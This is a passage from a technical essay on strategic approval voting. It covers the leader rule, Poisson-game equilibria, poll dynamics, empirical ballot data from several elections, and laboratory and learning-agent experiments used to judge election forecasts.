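| *a*, *c* | *a* | *a* and *b* | *b* and *c* | 7, 9, 6 | *b*, *a* |
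| *c*, *a* | *a* and *b* | *a* and *b* | *c* | 7, 7, 6 | *a*, *b* on the tie-break |
| *c*, *b* | *a* and *b* | *a* and *b* | *c* | 7, 7, 6 | *a*, *b* on the tie-break |

Only the expectation in the first row comes true. If voters hold any of the others, their ballots produce a different result from the one they expected. The leader rule therefore uses only the rankings to select one list of ballots from the 6,114 equilibria, and those ballots elect the Condorcet winner.

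### Why the Condorcet winner wins

Laslier proved that in a large electorate with strict preferences, any equilibrium without ties elects a Condorcet winner. Suppose voters expect *x*₁ to lead and *x*₂ to come second. Every voter marks only the one they prefer of these two, so the two vote shares add up to 100 percent. If *x*₁ does lead, *x*₁ has more than half and *x*₂ less than half. Every other candidate gets votes from exactly the voters who prefer them to *x*₁, and has a smaller share than *x*₂. So no candidate can beat *x*₁ in a two-way majority vote.

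The converse also requires that one rival do better against the Condorcet winner than all the others. If voters expect the Condorcet winner to lead and this rival to come second, their ballots produce that result. For the thirteen voters, the rival is *c*, who loses to *b* by fewer votes than *a* does. Laslier and Van der Straeten similarly find that in elections with several seats, a candidate wins in equilibrium only if at least half the voters approve them.

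If there is no Condorcet winner, then for any candidate the voters might expect to lead, a majority prefers some other candidate. Laslier concludes that every equilibrium in this case involves a tie for first or second place.

Ties can also occur in equilibrium when there is a Condorcet winner. Suppose the thirteen voters value their second choice at 5, halfway between 10 and 0, and think all three close races are equally likely. Everyone is then indifferent about also approving their second choice. If two *b*-supporters also approve *a* and three of the other ten voters also approve *b*, each candidate gets six votes. In a large electorate with these proportions, this is an equilibrium in Myerson and Weber's sense, because equal scores are consistent with the belief that all three close races are equally likely.

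The tie disappears if everyone values their second choice at 8. By the inequality given earlier, the *a*-supporters then leave out *b* only if a race between *a* and *b* is at least four times as likely as one between *b* and *c*, and the *c*-supporters leave out *b* only if it is at least four times less likely. These conditions can't both hold, so at least one group adds *b*, which gives *b* at least seven votes. So even here, a forecaster needs to know something about utilities to rule out the tie.

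### Getting there through polls

An equilibrium is more useful for prediction if voters can find it. Suppose a pollster reports how the thirteen voters would vote if everyone marked only their favourite. Candidate *c* leads with six votes and *a* is second with four. If all the voters apply the leader rule after each poll, *a* and *b* tie at seven in the next one, with *a* first on the tie-break. In the poll after that, *b* leads with nine votes and *c* is second with six. One more round gives *a* four votes, *b* seven and *c* six, and further polls don't change these scores.

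With three candidates and no exact ties, repeated polls always lead to the Condorcet winner if there is one, but with four candidates they may not. Laslier recalls an example by Brams and Fishburn in which voters who keep adjusting to polls end up in a cycle, even though there is a Condorcet winner. This can also happen under the leader rule.

Suppose 300 voters choose among *w*, *a*, *b* and *c*. Leaving *w* aside, 100 of them rank the candidates *a*, *b*, *c*, another 100 rank them *b*, *c*, *a*, and the rest rank them *c*, *a*, *b*. In each group, 51 voters rank *w* first and 49 rank *w* last, except that one of the 49 in the first group ranks *w* second, just after *a*. Candidate *w* beats *a* by 153 to 147 and both *b* and *c* by 154 to 146.

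| Expected first and second | Score of *w* | Score of *a* | Score of *b* | Score of *c* | Next poll's leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *w* | 153 | 147 | 100 | 200 | *c* |
| *c*, *w* | 154 | 100 | 200 | 146 | *b* |
| *b*, *w* | 154 | 200 | 146 | 100 | *a* |

Candidate *w* has a majority in every poll but never leads. If voters expected *w* to win and *a* to come second, their ballots would produce that result, but they never come to expect it when *a* leads the first poll.

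### A gap in the derivation

The theorem depends on the claim that a lower-placed candidate's most likely close race is against the leader. Laslier's proof compares a candidate's chances of tying with each of two weaker rivals, which explains why the leader's main opponent is the runner-up. It does not make the same comparison for two stronger rivals, and it leaves the case of three-way ties to the reader.

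Suppose voters intend to give *b*, *c* and *a* seven, six and four million votes, and one vote in a hundred goes unrecorded. Errors can only remove votes, so *a*, the third-placed candidate, can tie for first only if both *b* and *c* fall to about *a*'s level. For *a* to tie with just one of them, the other must fall further, which takes more errors. A three-way tie is therefore almost fifty times as likely as a tie between *a* and *b* alone, which is only about one and a half times as likely as a tie between *a* and *c* alone. These ratios do not grow with the electorate.

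A *b*-supporter deciding whether to add *a* therefore can't consider only the race between *a* and *b*, and may need to weigh utilities. The leader rule is easier to defend as a consequence of assumptions about beliefs, namely the ordering condition and the neglect of three-way ties. Durand, Macé and Núñez (2023), in *Voter coordination in elections*, group the later version of Laslier's model with Myerson and Weber's because both assume restrictions on the chances of close races instead of calculating them.

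### Random turnout

Poisson games are a way to calculate the chances. In these models, which Roger Myerson introduced, the number of voters is random and follows a Poisson distribution with mean *n*. Each voter's preferences are an independent draw from a distribution that everyone knows. The numbers of different ballots are then independent too, which makes the mathematics manageable. If *αn* voters on average cast one kind of ballot and *γn* cast another, the chance of equal numbers shrinks roughly like

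e^(−*n*(√*α* − √*γ*)²).

In a large electorate, even a small difference between two exponents makes one tie far more likely than another.

The candidates' scores are not independent, however, because one ballot can add to two of them. A ballot for both *a* and *c* raises both scores and leaves the gap between them unchanged. This can make a close race between the top two candidates less likely than one between the first and the third, as in the following electorate.

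| Voters per thousand | Ranking | Ballot |
|---|---|---|
| 495 | *c*, *a*, *b* | *a* and *c* |
| 10 | *c*, *b*, *a* | *b* and *c* |
| 15 | *a*, *b*, *c* | *a* |
| 480 | *b*, *a*, *c* | *b* |

More than half the voters rank *c* first, but *a* wins with 510 votes per thousand, ahead of *c* with 505 and *b* with 490. For *a* and *b* to tie, groups of 510 and 490 must turn out in equal numbers, and the chance of this shrinks like e^(−0.0002*n*). A tie between *a* and *c* depends only on the ballots that mark one and not the other. Per thousand voters, 15 of these ballots mark *a* and 10 mark *c*. That difference is proportionally much larger than 510 to 490, so the chance of a tie shrinks faster, like e^(−0.0005*n*). A tie between *b* and *c* for first place is even less likely, because *a* would also have to fall behind.

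Voters in a large electorate therefore concentrate on the race between *a* and *b*. Most of *c*'s supporters mark *a* to stop *b*, which keeps *a* ahead of *c*. No voter has a reason to change their ballot. Under the leader rule, *c*'s supporters would treat *c* as *a*'s main rival and stop marking *a*, and *c* would win.

*Condorcet consistency of approval voting* (Núñez, 2010) gives the first counterexample of this kind, in which a candidate whom more than half the voters rank first loses in equilibrium. The example shows that uncertainty alone does not guarantee that a Condorcet winner is elected, because the result depends on what voters are uncertain about.

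Correlated scores can also make an insincere ballot the best one. *Sincere Scoring Rules* (Núñez, 2010) proves that strategic voters are always sincere under approval voting in Poisson games with three candidates, but not always with more. Núñez (2014) finds two reasons for insincere voting. A voter may skip a candidate who has no votes, although suitable conditions on the strength of preferences prevent this. Correlated scores may also lead a voter to skip a candidate who does have votes, and this can follow from the ranking alone.

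### How often the Condorcet winner loses

Durand and colleagues study how common such failures are with three candidates. They distinguish ordinal equilibria, in which rankings determine every ballot, from cardinal equilibria, in which some voters' ballots depend on their utilities. In both kinds, as in the stable equilibria mentioned earlier, every voter approves exactly one of the two candidates in the main race, so the two kinds differ only in how voters treat the third candidate. In an ordinal equilibrium, the third candidate is far more likely to be in a close race with one of the main candidates than with the other. In a cardinal equilibrium, the probabilities of these two races shrink at the same rate, so voters who rank the third candidate second have to weigh their utilities.

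Neither kind of equilibrium fits Myerson and Weber's account of beliefs. Durand and colleagues prove in an earlier version of the work that no stable equilibrium (one that survives small errors in voters' beliefs about the ballots) satisfies the ordering condition. In ordinal equilibria, the main race is always between the candidates with the highest and lowest scores, as in the example above.

If there is a Condorcet winner and every ranking has some supporters, that candidate wins in at least one equilibrium. If voters' utilities for their second choices also follow the same symmetric distribution whatever their ranking, the Condorcet winner wins in every cardinal equilibrium.

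Durand and colleagues drew 10,000 random distributions of voters over the six possible rankings to look for bad ordinal equilibria. Of the distributions with a Condorcet winner, 29.4 percent had an ordinal equilibrium, but only 0.1 percent had one that elected another candidate. Cases like Núñez's counterexample are therefore rare under this way of drawing preferences, though they could be more or less common in actual electorates.

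They also simulated election campaigns. Each starts with a random poll that need not reflect anyone's preferences. After each poll, some voters switch to their best ballot, given a weighted average of past polls. The next table shows the results of 10,000 campaigns for each rule.

| Rule | Polls settle down, all elections | Condorcet winner elected, if there is one |
|---|---|---|
| Approval voting | 95.2% | 99.96% |
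| Plurality voting | 100% | 66.1% |
| Every voter must mark two names | 0% | 49.5% |

Under approval voting, the polls settled in 99.97 percent of elections with a Condorcet winner but only 19.3 percent of those without. Under plurality voting they always settled, but often on a pair of candidates that excluded the Condorcet winner. A forecaster would need to know which two candidates the first poll had made look serious under plurality voting, but could almost ignore that poll under approval voting.

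A forecaster who knows only the voters' rankings could usually name the winner but could not predict the ballots of about a third of the electorate. In the simulated approval elections, 47.2 percent of voters would mark only their favourite whatever their utilities, and 18.5 percent would always mark two names. For the other 34.3 percent, the choice depended on how much they liked their second candidate, which rankings do not show.

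### When the chance of mattering is too small

These models work only if the chance of deciding the election outweighs any other reason for choosing a ballot. In the example with 510, 505 and 490 votes per thousand, the chance of a tie between *a* and *b* in an electorate of 100,000 is at most about two in a billion. A voter who would gain 10 units of utility by breaking the tie can therefore expect to gain at most about 20 billionths of a unit. A bonus of one millionth of a unit for an honest ballot is at least about fifty times as large.

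In earlier sections, voters knew one another's ballots, so a secondary preference only had to be too small to make up for a worse winner. Under uncertainty, voters multiply the difference between winners by the chance that their ballot changes the winner, so a secondary preference that was small enough before can now determine how they vote. A forecaster who relies on uncertainty therefore assumes that voters have no secondary preferences or even weaker ones.

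Durand and colleagues test a less extreme case by adding voters who always mark only their favourite. Even when these voters are half the electorate, approval voting elects the Condorcet winner clearly more often than the other two rules. The simulations suggest that the predicted winner does not depend on everybody voting strategically, although they assume the forecaster knows what the other half will do.

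### Uncertainty without probabilities

Meir and colleagues object that most people are bad at estimating probabilities and could not easily check whether they were playing Myerson and Weber's equilibrium. They praise the leader rule for avoiding this difficulty, but see no natural way to extend it to plurality voting. Under their alternative, local dominance, voters treat every result reasonably close to a poll as possible, without assigning probabilities to the results. A voter abandons a ballot if another does at least as well in all of these results and better in at least one.

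In their plurality example above, a *c*-supporter who prefers *b* to *a* now thinks *a* and *b* might actually be tied but *c* is too far behind to win. Voting for *b* may then help and can't hurt, so the voter switches. Meir and colleagues prove that plurality equilibria of this kind exist for a broad class of assumptions about which results voters consider possible. They also show that voters quickly reach one if they start from honest ballots and take turns revising them.

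These proofs cover only plurality voting, but the idea is easy to try on approval ballots. Suppose the thirteen-voter electorate is a hundred times larger, and a poll gives *a*, *b* and *c* 400, 700 and 600 votes. If voters think each score could be wrong by up to 60, then *b* and *c* could tie, but *a* cannot win. The *a*-supporters add *b* and the *c*-supporters leave *b* out, as under the leader rule. The *b*-supporters have no reason either to add *a* or to leave *a* out, so predicting their ballots again requires a secondary preference.

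If voters think the scores could be wrong by up to 200, *a* might win. An *a*-supporter who also approves *b* could then help *b* beat *c*, which they want, or help *b* beat *a*, which they don't. Neither ballot dominates the other, and the same is true for the other two groups. Some voters remain indifferent if there is too little uncertainty, but if there is too much, the rule doesn't determine how to vote unless voters also judge which results are more likely.

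### Agents that learn to vote

Computer agents can also learn to vote by trial and error. In *Strategic Behavior, Fairness, and Social Optimality in Multi-Winner Elections under Uncertainty*, Bürgermeister, Dong and Lewicki (2026) trained agents with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network adjusts its choices to earn a higher reward. The agents cast approval ballots to elect a committee, and each agent's reward was its utility from the result. The elections had up to 40 voters and 20 candidates.

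In the setting closest to a secret ballot, each agent knew its own preferences but not the others'. The experiments used rankings drawn from several standard distributions and varied how sharply utility fell from one rank to the next. In all these settings, the agents learned to approve their top *k* candidates, with *k* small to moderate. They did not all learn to approve everyone or no one, and repeated training runs gave stable results. Several cutoffs can be equilibria, so the learning process helped select among them.

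These equilibria are approximate. An agent could gain at most 0.05 by switching strategies, on a scale where each voter's utilities for all the candidates add up to 1. With twenty candidates, a voter's average utility for a candidate is 0.05, so the remaining incentive to switch could be substantial.

The results also do not transfer directly to ordinary approval voting, which elects the candidates with the most approvals. Bürgermeister and colleagues studied the Method of Equal Shares and sequential versions of two other committee rules, Proportional Approval Voting and Chamberlin–Courant. Under such rules, helping to elect one candidate can reduce a voter's influence over the remaining seats. In examples built to reward misreporting, agents who knew everyone's preferences often learned to withhold approval from their own favourite, which never helps a voter under ordinary approval voting.

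The cutoffs also depended on the rule. Agents approved fewer candidates under the Chamberlin–Courant version than under the other two, and usually fewer than would have maximised total utility. The researchers then simplified the game so that each voter chose only a cutoff, and ran 576 experiments. Requiring each voter to approve a minimum number of candidates, equal to 40 percent of the number of seats rounded down, raised total utility in about half the experiments and lowered it in 3 percent.

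Even a reliable finding that people choose small or moderate cutoffs would not be enough to predict the winner of the thirteen-voter election, because *c* wins if everyone marks one name and *b* wins if everyone marks two.

### Voters who expect different winners

In Myerson and Weber's model, voters share the same beliefs, and the leader rule predicts *b* because all thirteen voters expect the same two candidates to lead. Without a poll that everyone trusts, their expectations may differ. If each group expects its own favourite to win, voters following the leader rule mark only their favourite, and *c*, the Condorcet loser, wins. If each group instead expects its last choice to win, everyone marks two names and *b* wins unanimously.

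Accurate polls would correct both mistakes, and with three candidates the voters would then move towards the ballots that elect *b*. In a single vote without polls, the voters cannot correct them. A forecaster would have to find out whom each group expects to win, which the rankings do not show.

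## Checking predictions against real ballots

Different assumptions about the thirteen voters lead to different winners, even when their rankings stay the same. Real ballots can help a forecaster choose among these assumptions. The forecaster can count how many names voters mark, check whether they skip a candidate they prefer to one they approve, and see whether their ballots change with the polls.

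### What each assumption predicts

The table gives the predictions for a large electorate, where almost nobody is pivotal.

| Assumption | Names per ballot | Skipped candidates | Effect of a new poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium alone | any number | possible | none required |
| Weak truth bias | any number | none | none required |
| Honest ballot is the favourite alone | one | none | none |
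| Above-average rule | depends on utilities | none | none |
| Laziness, with abstention | almost everyone abstains | none | none |
| Laziness, with admissible ballots only | one | none | none |
| Preference for long admissible ballots | all but one | none | none |
| Leader rule | depends on where the expected leader stands in the voter's ranking | none | ballots may change if the expected leader or runner-up changes |

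Ballots alone can rarely refute the first assumption. Any result with a lead of at least three votes is a Nash equilibrium whatever the voters want, and even a very close result can be one. Regenwetter, Grofman and Marley (2002) give the ballots from an election at the Society for Social Choice and Welfare, whose members study voting, in *On the model dependence of majority preference relations*. Candidate *A* won with 32 approvals, *C* had 30 and *B* had 15. If all the ballots were sincere, no single voter could have gained by changing theirs, because anyone who preferred *C* to *A* could have narrowed the gap by only one vote. But eleven people approved *B* alone, and any three of them could have elected *C* by also approving *C*.

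Laziness with abstention is easy to rule out because it allows at most one vote per seat in equilibrium. Testing the remaining assumptions requires a closer look at the ballots.

### How many names voters mark

In *Approval Voting in Scientific and Engineering Societies*, Brams and Fishburn (1992) studied some of the first large elections to use approval voting. In the Mathematical Association of America's 1987 election, 3,081 of 3,924 voters cast bullet votes, marking only one of the five candidates. The other 843 marked 2.3 names on average. Brams and Fishburn also published the ballots from the 1988 election for president-elect of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), where a smaller share of voters cast bullet votes.

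Students at Dartmouth College used approval voting to elect their student body president from 2011 to 2016. More than 80 percent of voters marked only one name in 2014 and again in 2016.

St. Louis first used approval voting in its March 2021 mayoral primary, in which the two candidates with the most approvals advance to a general election. St. Louis Magazine's *Tishaura Jones and Cara Spencer are moving on* reports that 57 percent of voters approved Jones and 46 percent approved Spencer. The 2025 ballot records are more detailed: approval.vote's *St. Louis, MO Mayor* (2025) shows how many candidates voters approved and which ones they approved together. Its *St. Louis, MO Comptroller* (2025) covers another contest held the same day.

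For Fargo, the site gives totals in *Fargo, ND City Commissioner* (2020), *Fargo, ND Mayor* (2022) and *Fargo, ND City Commissioner* (2024).

| Election | Candidates | Places to fill | Ballots | Approvals per ballot | Bullet votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical Association, 1987 | 5 | 1 | 3,924 | 1.3 | 79% |
| IEEE, 1988 | 4 | 1 | 54,204 | 1.5 | 62% |
| Fargo commission, 2020 | 7 | 2 | 18,805 | 2.3 | – |
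| Fargo mayor, 2022 | 7 | 1 | 15,090 | 1.6 | – |
| Fargo commission, 2024 | 7 | 2 | 14,781 | 2.2 | – |
| St. Louis mayor, 2025 | 4 | 2 in the general election | 34,945 | 1.4 | 67% |
| St. Louis comptroller, 2025 | 3 | 2 in the general election | 33,667 | 1.2 | 77–89% |

The first two rows leave out ballots that marked nobody or everybody. The range for the comptroller comes from the totals. The lower figure is correct if everyone who marked more than one name marked two, and the higher figure is correct if they all marked three. The Fargo totals fit too many mixtures to give a useful range.

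Fargo will add no more elections to the table because the governor signed a state ban on approval voting in April 2025 (Marshall Independent, *ND governor signs bill doing away with Fargo’s unusual voting system*, 2025). *House Bill No. 1297* (North Dakota Legislative Assembly, 2025) also prohibits ranked-choice voting. California might eventually supply far more data. In November 2026, supporters there got permission to collect the 546,651 signatures needed for an initiative that would introduce approval voting in non-presidential primaries (Winger, *California Initiative for Approval Voting*, 2026).

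These figures are strong evidence against a general preference for long ballots. Voters with that preference would approve everyone except their last choice, but only 1 percent did so in the Mathematical Association's election, 6 percent in the St. Louis mayoral primary and 11 percent at the IEEE. Most of the long ballots at the IEEE were also obviously meant to defeat a critic of the leadership. One such critic, Irwin Feerst, had come within 242 votes of winning in 1986, when two official nominees split the vote. In 1988, 5,605 members approved everyone except the outspoken critic, whom Brams and Fishburn label *C*, while only 380 left out one of the other three candidates.

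### Testing the leader rule without rankings

The leader rule predicts that a voter will approve exactly one of the two candidates they expect to finish first and second, and this can be checked without knowing how the voter ranks the candidates.

At the IEEE, candidates *A* and *D* came first and second, but only 48 percent of the ballots in the table contain exactly one of them, while 23 percent contain both and 29 percent neither. After the scare of 1986, many members may have thought *C* was the main threat to *A*, and 67 percent of ballots contain exactly one of those two. No other pair has a higher share. So if all members had the same expectations, at least a third of them did not follow the rule. Their expectations may well have differed, but the published counts don't record them.

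The rule seems to do better in St. Louis, where 84 percent of the 2025 mayoral ballots approve exactly one of the top two candidates, Cara Spencer and Tishaura Jones. But most of these are bullet votes, which people can cast for a leading candidate without thinking about the race at all.

The theory for elections with several seats also fits this primary better, because two candidates advance. Spencer was far ahead with 68 percent approval, so the contest a vote might decide was for second place, between Jones with 33 percent and Michael Butler with 25. Each voter should therefore have approved whichever of those two they would rather see advance. Some of Spencer's supporters may have preferred the weaker opponent, but that would also have been a reason to approve only one of the two.

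Only about 45 percent of ballots approve exactly one of Jones and Butler, and nearly half approve neither. More than 14,000 people approved only Spencer, which gave them no influence over second place. Some may have been indifferent between the other candidates. For the rest, a secondary preference or a habit from plurality voting is a more natural explanation than strategy.

### Why a bullet vote has many explanations

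FairVote, an advocacy group critical of approval voting, gives a strategic explanation for bullet votes in *New Lessons from Problems with Approval Voting in Practice*. It expects most people to mark only one name because approving a second candidate can make their first choice lose. Some voters may mark one name for this reason, but voters with other motives can cast the same ballot.

In the thirteen-voter election, a *c*-supporter, who ranks *c* over *b* over *a*, may mark *c* alone because they think only *c* is any good or because they don't want to bother with a second name. They may also be following the leader rule because they expect *b* to lead and *c* to come second. We can't tell which from a single ballot, but we might be able to with a second ballot cast under different circumstances.

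| How the *c*-supporter decides | Ballot if the poll has *b* first and *c* second | Ballot if the poll has *b* first and *a* second |
|---|---|---|
| Leader rule | *c* | *b* and *c* |
| Honest ballot is the favourite alone | *c* | *c* |
| Lazy, but always casts an admissible ballot | *c* | *c* |
| Above-average rule, with *b* worth 2 out of 10 | *c* | *c* |
| Above-average rule, with *b* worth 8 out of 10 | *b* and *c* | *b* and *c* |

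Researchers can distinguish the leader rule from the others by changing the poll. To tell honesty from laziness, they need information about voters' utilities. For example, if voters who like two candidates almost equally still mark only one when nothing is at stake between the two, laziness becomes more plausible.

Voters may also mark only one name out of habit. In a study of professional societies that Scheuerman and colleagues cite, many people seemed to treat approval elections as plurality elections and marked only their favourite. Knowing the theory doesn't seem to prevent this, since 63 of 71 voters at the Society for Social Choice and Welfare marked one name. These experts may have had good strategic reasons, but we can't tell from their ballots.

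In St. Louis, 61 percent of the people who approved Spencer approved nobody else, compared with 16 percent of those who approved Butler. Some of Butler's supporters probably added a stronger candidate to avoid wasting their votes, but these figures can't show how many, because the records don't include anyone's favourite. Many of Butler's approvals may have come from people who liked Spencer best and added Butler as a second choice.

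### An election with rankings and two kinds of ballot

*An Experiment in Approval Voting* (Fishburn and Little, 1986) describes a test that avoids some of these problems. In 1985, The Institute of Management Sciences sent its members a nonbinding test ballot with the official one. On the test ballot, members ranked the candidates and marked those they approved. Of the 1,851 members who voted officially, 1,579 also returned the test ballot.

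| Contest | Candidates | Seats | Marked one name | Marked two | Marked three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 1 | 46% | 49% | 5% |
| Second | 3 | 1 | 54% | 33% | 13% |
| Third | 5 | 2 | 8% | 46% | 45% |

The ballots were almost entirely sincere. In the third contest, only nine of roughly 1,400 people approved a candidate while leaving out one they had ranked higher. The test ballot did not affect the outcome, so members had nothing to gain by voting insincerely. Ranking the same candidates on the same sheet may also have encouraged them to be consistent. These ballots therefore support weak truth bias only where strategy does not matter, which is the situation the assumption describes.

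Strong truth bias with one fixed ballot length predicts less accurately. The same people marked one name in some contests and two or three in others, so a forecaster cannot treat "marks one name" as a lasting trait of a voter. The number of seats seems to affect how many names people mark. Voters most often approved two candidates in the contest for two seats, and Fargo's voters also averaged a little over two approvals when electing two commissioners.

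The first contest also shows how a cutoff can change the winner. In the official plurality vote, *C* beat *B* by 835 votes to 827, with 166 for *A*. On the test ballots, *B* had 1,038 approvals and *C* had 908. Of the members who officially voted for *C*, 43 percent also approved *B*, but only 27 percent of *B*'s voters approved *C*. *A*'s voters also approved *B* more often than they approved *C*.

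Fishburn and Little used the rankings to estimate a two-way race between *B* and *C* and found an almost exact tie. Even a forecaster with a complete list of rankings would therefore have had little basis for predicting the winner. The winner under approval voting depended on which voters were willing to mark a second name.

### Zurich's seven seats

A test of strategic voting needs an election with real consequences and a separate measure of what voters want. Lachat, Laslier and Van der Straeten (2015), in *Strategic Voting under Committee Approval*, had both for the 2011 government election in the canton of Zurich, where nine registered candidates competed for seven seats.

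An online survey asked respondents to rate every candidate from 0 to 10 and to report their votes. Of 1,192 respondents, 451 did not vote and 239 left at least one candidate unrated, leaving 502 for the analysis. These 502 were probably better informed than most voters. They approved 4.39 registered candidates on average, compared with 3.96 in the official results.

Lachat and colleagues tested Laslier and Van der Straeten's theory for elections with several seats. Martin Graf, a Green, beat Hans Hollenstein, a Christian Democrat, by 2,328 votes for the last of the seven seats. According to the theory, voters should compare each of the seven winners with Hollenstein and each of the two losers with Graf, and approve each candidate they prefer to that opponent, as long as they have any of their seven votes left. The survey had not asked whom people expected to win, so the researchers assumed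 that voters anticipated the official result. When a respondent rated two candidates equally, the researchers broke the tie at random, using 100 copies of each respondent.

| | Observed | Predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals per ballot | 4.39 | 4.23 |
| Ballots with one name | 7% | 5% |
| Ballots with seven names | 23% | 12% |

The theory correctly predicted 69 percent of the 4,518 decisions about whether to approve a candidate. It got all nine decisions right on only 6.5 percent of ballots and at least seven right on 48 percent.

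The theory was right 69 percent of the time. Ignoring the ratings and guessing that every respondent would side with the majority of the sample on each candidate would have been right 57 percent of the time. For Maja Ingold, the weakest candidate, the theory was right only 59 percent of the time, while the simple guess, that nobody would approve her, would have been right 69 percent of the time.

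The improvement also may not come from strategy. On average, respondents rated Graf 5.3 and Hollenstein 5.2, while the average rating across all nine candidates was 5.0. A voter who compared everyone with Graf or Hollenstein would therefore often cast nearly the same ballot as one who ignored the race and approved everyone above their own average. Lachat and colleagues did not test the above-average rule, so we do not know whether it would have predicted the ballots just as well.

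They did test a different belief, based on a poll two weeks before the election that had placed Markus Kägi of the right-wing Swiss People's Party eighth. He went on to finish fifth. Voters who believed the poll should have compared the expected winners with Kägi. The sample liked him less than Hollenstein, so these voters should have approved more people. Under this belief, the predicted average rose from 4.23 to 4.9 names per ballot, but the share of decisions predicted correctly fell only from 69 to 68 percent. The data therefore give little basis for choosing between two beliefs that lead to clearly different ballots.

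Laziness explains these ballots poorly, because only 7 percent marked a single name. The surplus of full ballots suggests that voters prefer to mark more names, or perhaps that they habitually mark as many names as there are seats.

The ballot recommended under the theory was sincere for 90 percent of respondents, but the analysis does not report how many of the actual ballots were sincere. Lachat and colleagues attribute the high percentage partly to the unusual election, in which seven of nine candidates won.

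### Experiments with assigned preferences

In a laboratory, researchers can set how much each result is worth to a participant instead of relying on ratings. In *Strategic, Sincere and Heuristic Voting under Four Election Rules*, Blais, Laslier and colleagues (2009) gave each participant a position on a line and a preference for candidates closer to it. Rational choice theory predicted individual votes very well under plurality and approval voting, but poorly in two-round elections, where the best vote is harder to work out. Blais and colleagues concluded that people vote strategically when the calculations are not too demanding, and otherwise use simple rules of thumb or vote sincerely.

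Elections with several seats and incomplete information are more demanding. Scheuerman, Harman and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling Voters in Multi-Winner Approval Voting*, recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants saw how much each candidate was worth to them and how the votes stood so far, sometimes with ballots still missing. Scheuerman and colleagues compared their votes with several rules of thumb:

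- **Complete.** Approve every candidate with a positive value.
- **Take the *X* best.** Approve a fixed number of favourites, for example as many as there are seats.
- **Attainability and utility.** Weigh how much a candidate is worth against how likely they seem to win.

Suppose *A*, *B*, *C*, *D* and *E* are worth 5, 10, 1, 25 and 0 cents to the voter. The complete ballot contains *A*, *B*, *C* and *D*, and the ballot for the two best contains *D* and *B*. Both ballots are sincere. In this experiment, "honest" has yet another meaning because it refers to the complete ballot, whose cutoff is zero rather than the voter's average.

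The third rule needs a measure of how likely a candidate seems to win. When no ballots are missing, it is

attainability = 1/2 + (1/π) × arctan[β(*s*/*r* − 1/(*mk*))],

where *s* is the candidate's votes so far, *r* is the number of approvals cast for all candidates, *m* is the number of candidates and *k* the number of seats. A higher β makes the voter react more sharply to differences in votes. With five candidates, one seat and a β of 10, a candidate with 40 percent of the approvals has an attainability of 0.85, and one with 10 percent has 0.25. If there are two seats, the second candidate's attainability rises to 0.5. When ballots are missing, the model averages over all the possible final numbers of approvals.

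Participants generally departed from the complete ballot when doing so got them a better result, but they often missed the best ballot. They frequently used the simple rules, yet none of the existing models predicted their votes accurately. Scheuerman and colleagues did better with a new version of the third rule, which adds a minimum score that a candidate must reach before the voter approves them. A forecaster would have to estimate this additional cutoff from earlier votes.

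An earlier paper, *Heuristic Strategies in Uncertain Approval Voting Environments* (2019), found that participants did not vote completely truthfully when one candidate had almost no value or negative value to them, but tended to vote truthfully when neutral candidates were leading.

These experiments and the Doodle comparison of open and hidden polls suggest that voters adjust their ballots to the contest, which is evidence against any model that fixes ballots in advance. But the rational model that worked in a simple laboratory election does not work in harder ones, and few real electorates have the information that the laboratory participants had.

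### Reasoning from ballots back to rankings

Even if rankings don't determine approval ballots, the ballots might reveal the rankings. Regenwetter and Grofman (1998), in *Approval Voting, Borda Winners, and Condorcet Winners*, tried to reconstruct voters' rankings from approval ballots in ten three-candidate elections and mock elections. In the seven that suited their method, they found strong evidence that approval voting elected the Condorcet winner where there was one, and it always elected the Borda winner.

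The method relies on two assumptions. As Regenwetter and Grofman explain in *Choosing Subsets*, each voter ranks all the candidates and approves some number of them from the top, which is another way of saying that every ballot is sincere. The number of names must also be unrelated to the ranking. People who rank *a* first, for instance, must be just as likely to mark two names as people who rank *c* first. The probability of a ballot *Y* is then

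P(*Y*) = P(the voter marks |*Y*| names) × P(the candidates in *Y* are the voter's top |*Y*|),

where |*Y*| is the number of names on the ballot.

With three candidates, the bullet votes then show how often each candidate comes first in the voters' rankings. Ballots approving two candidates show how often the remaining candidate comes last. For each candidate, these two shares cannot add up to more than 100 percent, because nobody ranks the same candidate both first and last.

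Strategic voters can easily break this rule. Under the leader rule, the thirteen voters' final ballots are four for *a* and *b*, three for *b* alone and six for *c* alone. Two-thirds of the bullet votes name *c*, so the method implies that two-thirds of voters rank *c* first. But all the two-name ballots leave out *c*, which would mean that everyone ranks *c* last. The method therefore cannot reconstruct any set of rankings from these ballots, even though they are all sincere and come from ordinary rankings.

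The published ballots for the three unsuitable elections fail in this way, but this rests on very little evidence, because only five, one and one of the ballots name two candidates. In two of the three elections, a single voter's ballot therefore determines which candidate the method places last in everyone's ranking.

We can directly check the assumption about ballot length in the management scientists' first contest, because we also know how members voted when they could choose only one candidate. Among the bullet votes on the test ballot, *B* led *C* by 50 percent to 41. In the official vote, *B* had 45 percent and *C* had 46. The bullet votes overstate *B*'s share of first choices because *C*'s supporters were more likely to add a second name. In this election, the number of names a voter chose was related to the voter's ranking, even though the ballots had passed the method's own test.

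Regenwetter and colleagues later compared this method with one that assumes all voters have two-level preferences. Under that assumption, approval voting always elects the Condorcet winner if there is one. They applied both methods to twelve elections, including the original ten. The first method worked for nine, and the two methods agreed fully in three of these and partly in the other six. In two of the nine, the first method also allowed for a majority cycle.

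They conclude that approval ballots don't reveal majority preferences without a model of how voters choose their ballots. A forecaster who wants to use old ballots to learn about a future electorate's rankings therefore first has to assume where voters set their cutoffs.

### How to judge a forecast

A reader can ask the following questions about a forecast for an approval election. The examples use the forecast that *b* will get seven votes, *c* six and *a* four in the thirteen-voter election.

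1. **How does the forecast break ties?** Here it makes no difference, because *b* wins outright. But if voters add a second name only when they must, *a* or *b* can win with six votes, and either victory relies on the alphabetical rule to break a tie with *c*.
2. **Where is each voter's cutoff?** If all thirteen approve one name, *c* wins, and if they all approve two, *b* wins.
3. **What do voters do when their ballot makes no difference?** With admissible ballots, a preference for long ballots leads to *b*, but a preference for short ones allows any of the three to win.
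4. **Whom do voters expect to lead, and do they agree?** The forecast follows if they share accurate expectations. If each group expects its own favourite to win, the leader rule elects *c*.
5. **Does the winner change when one of these answers changes?** If so, the forecast needs evidence for that answer from the electorate in question.

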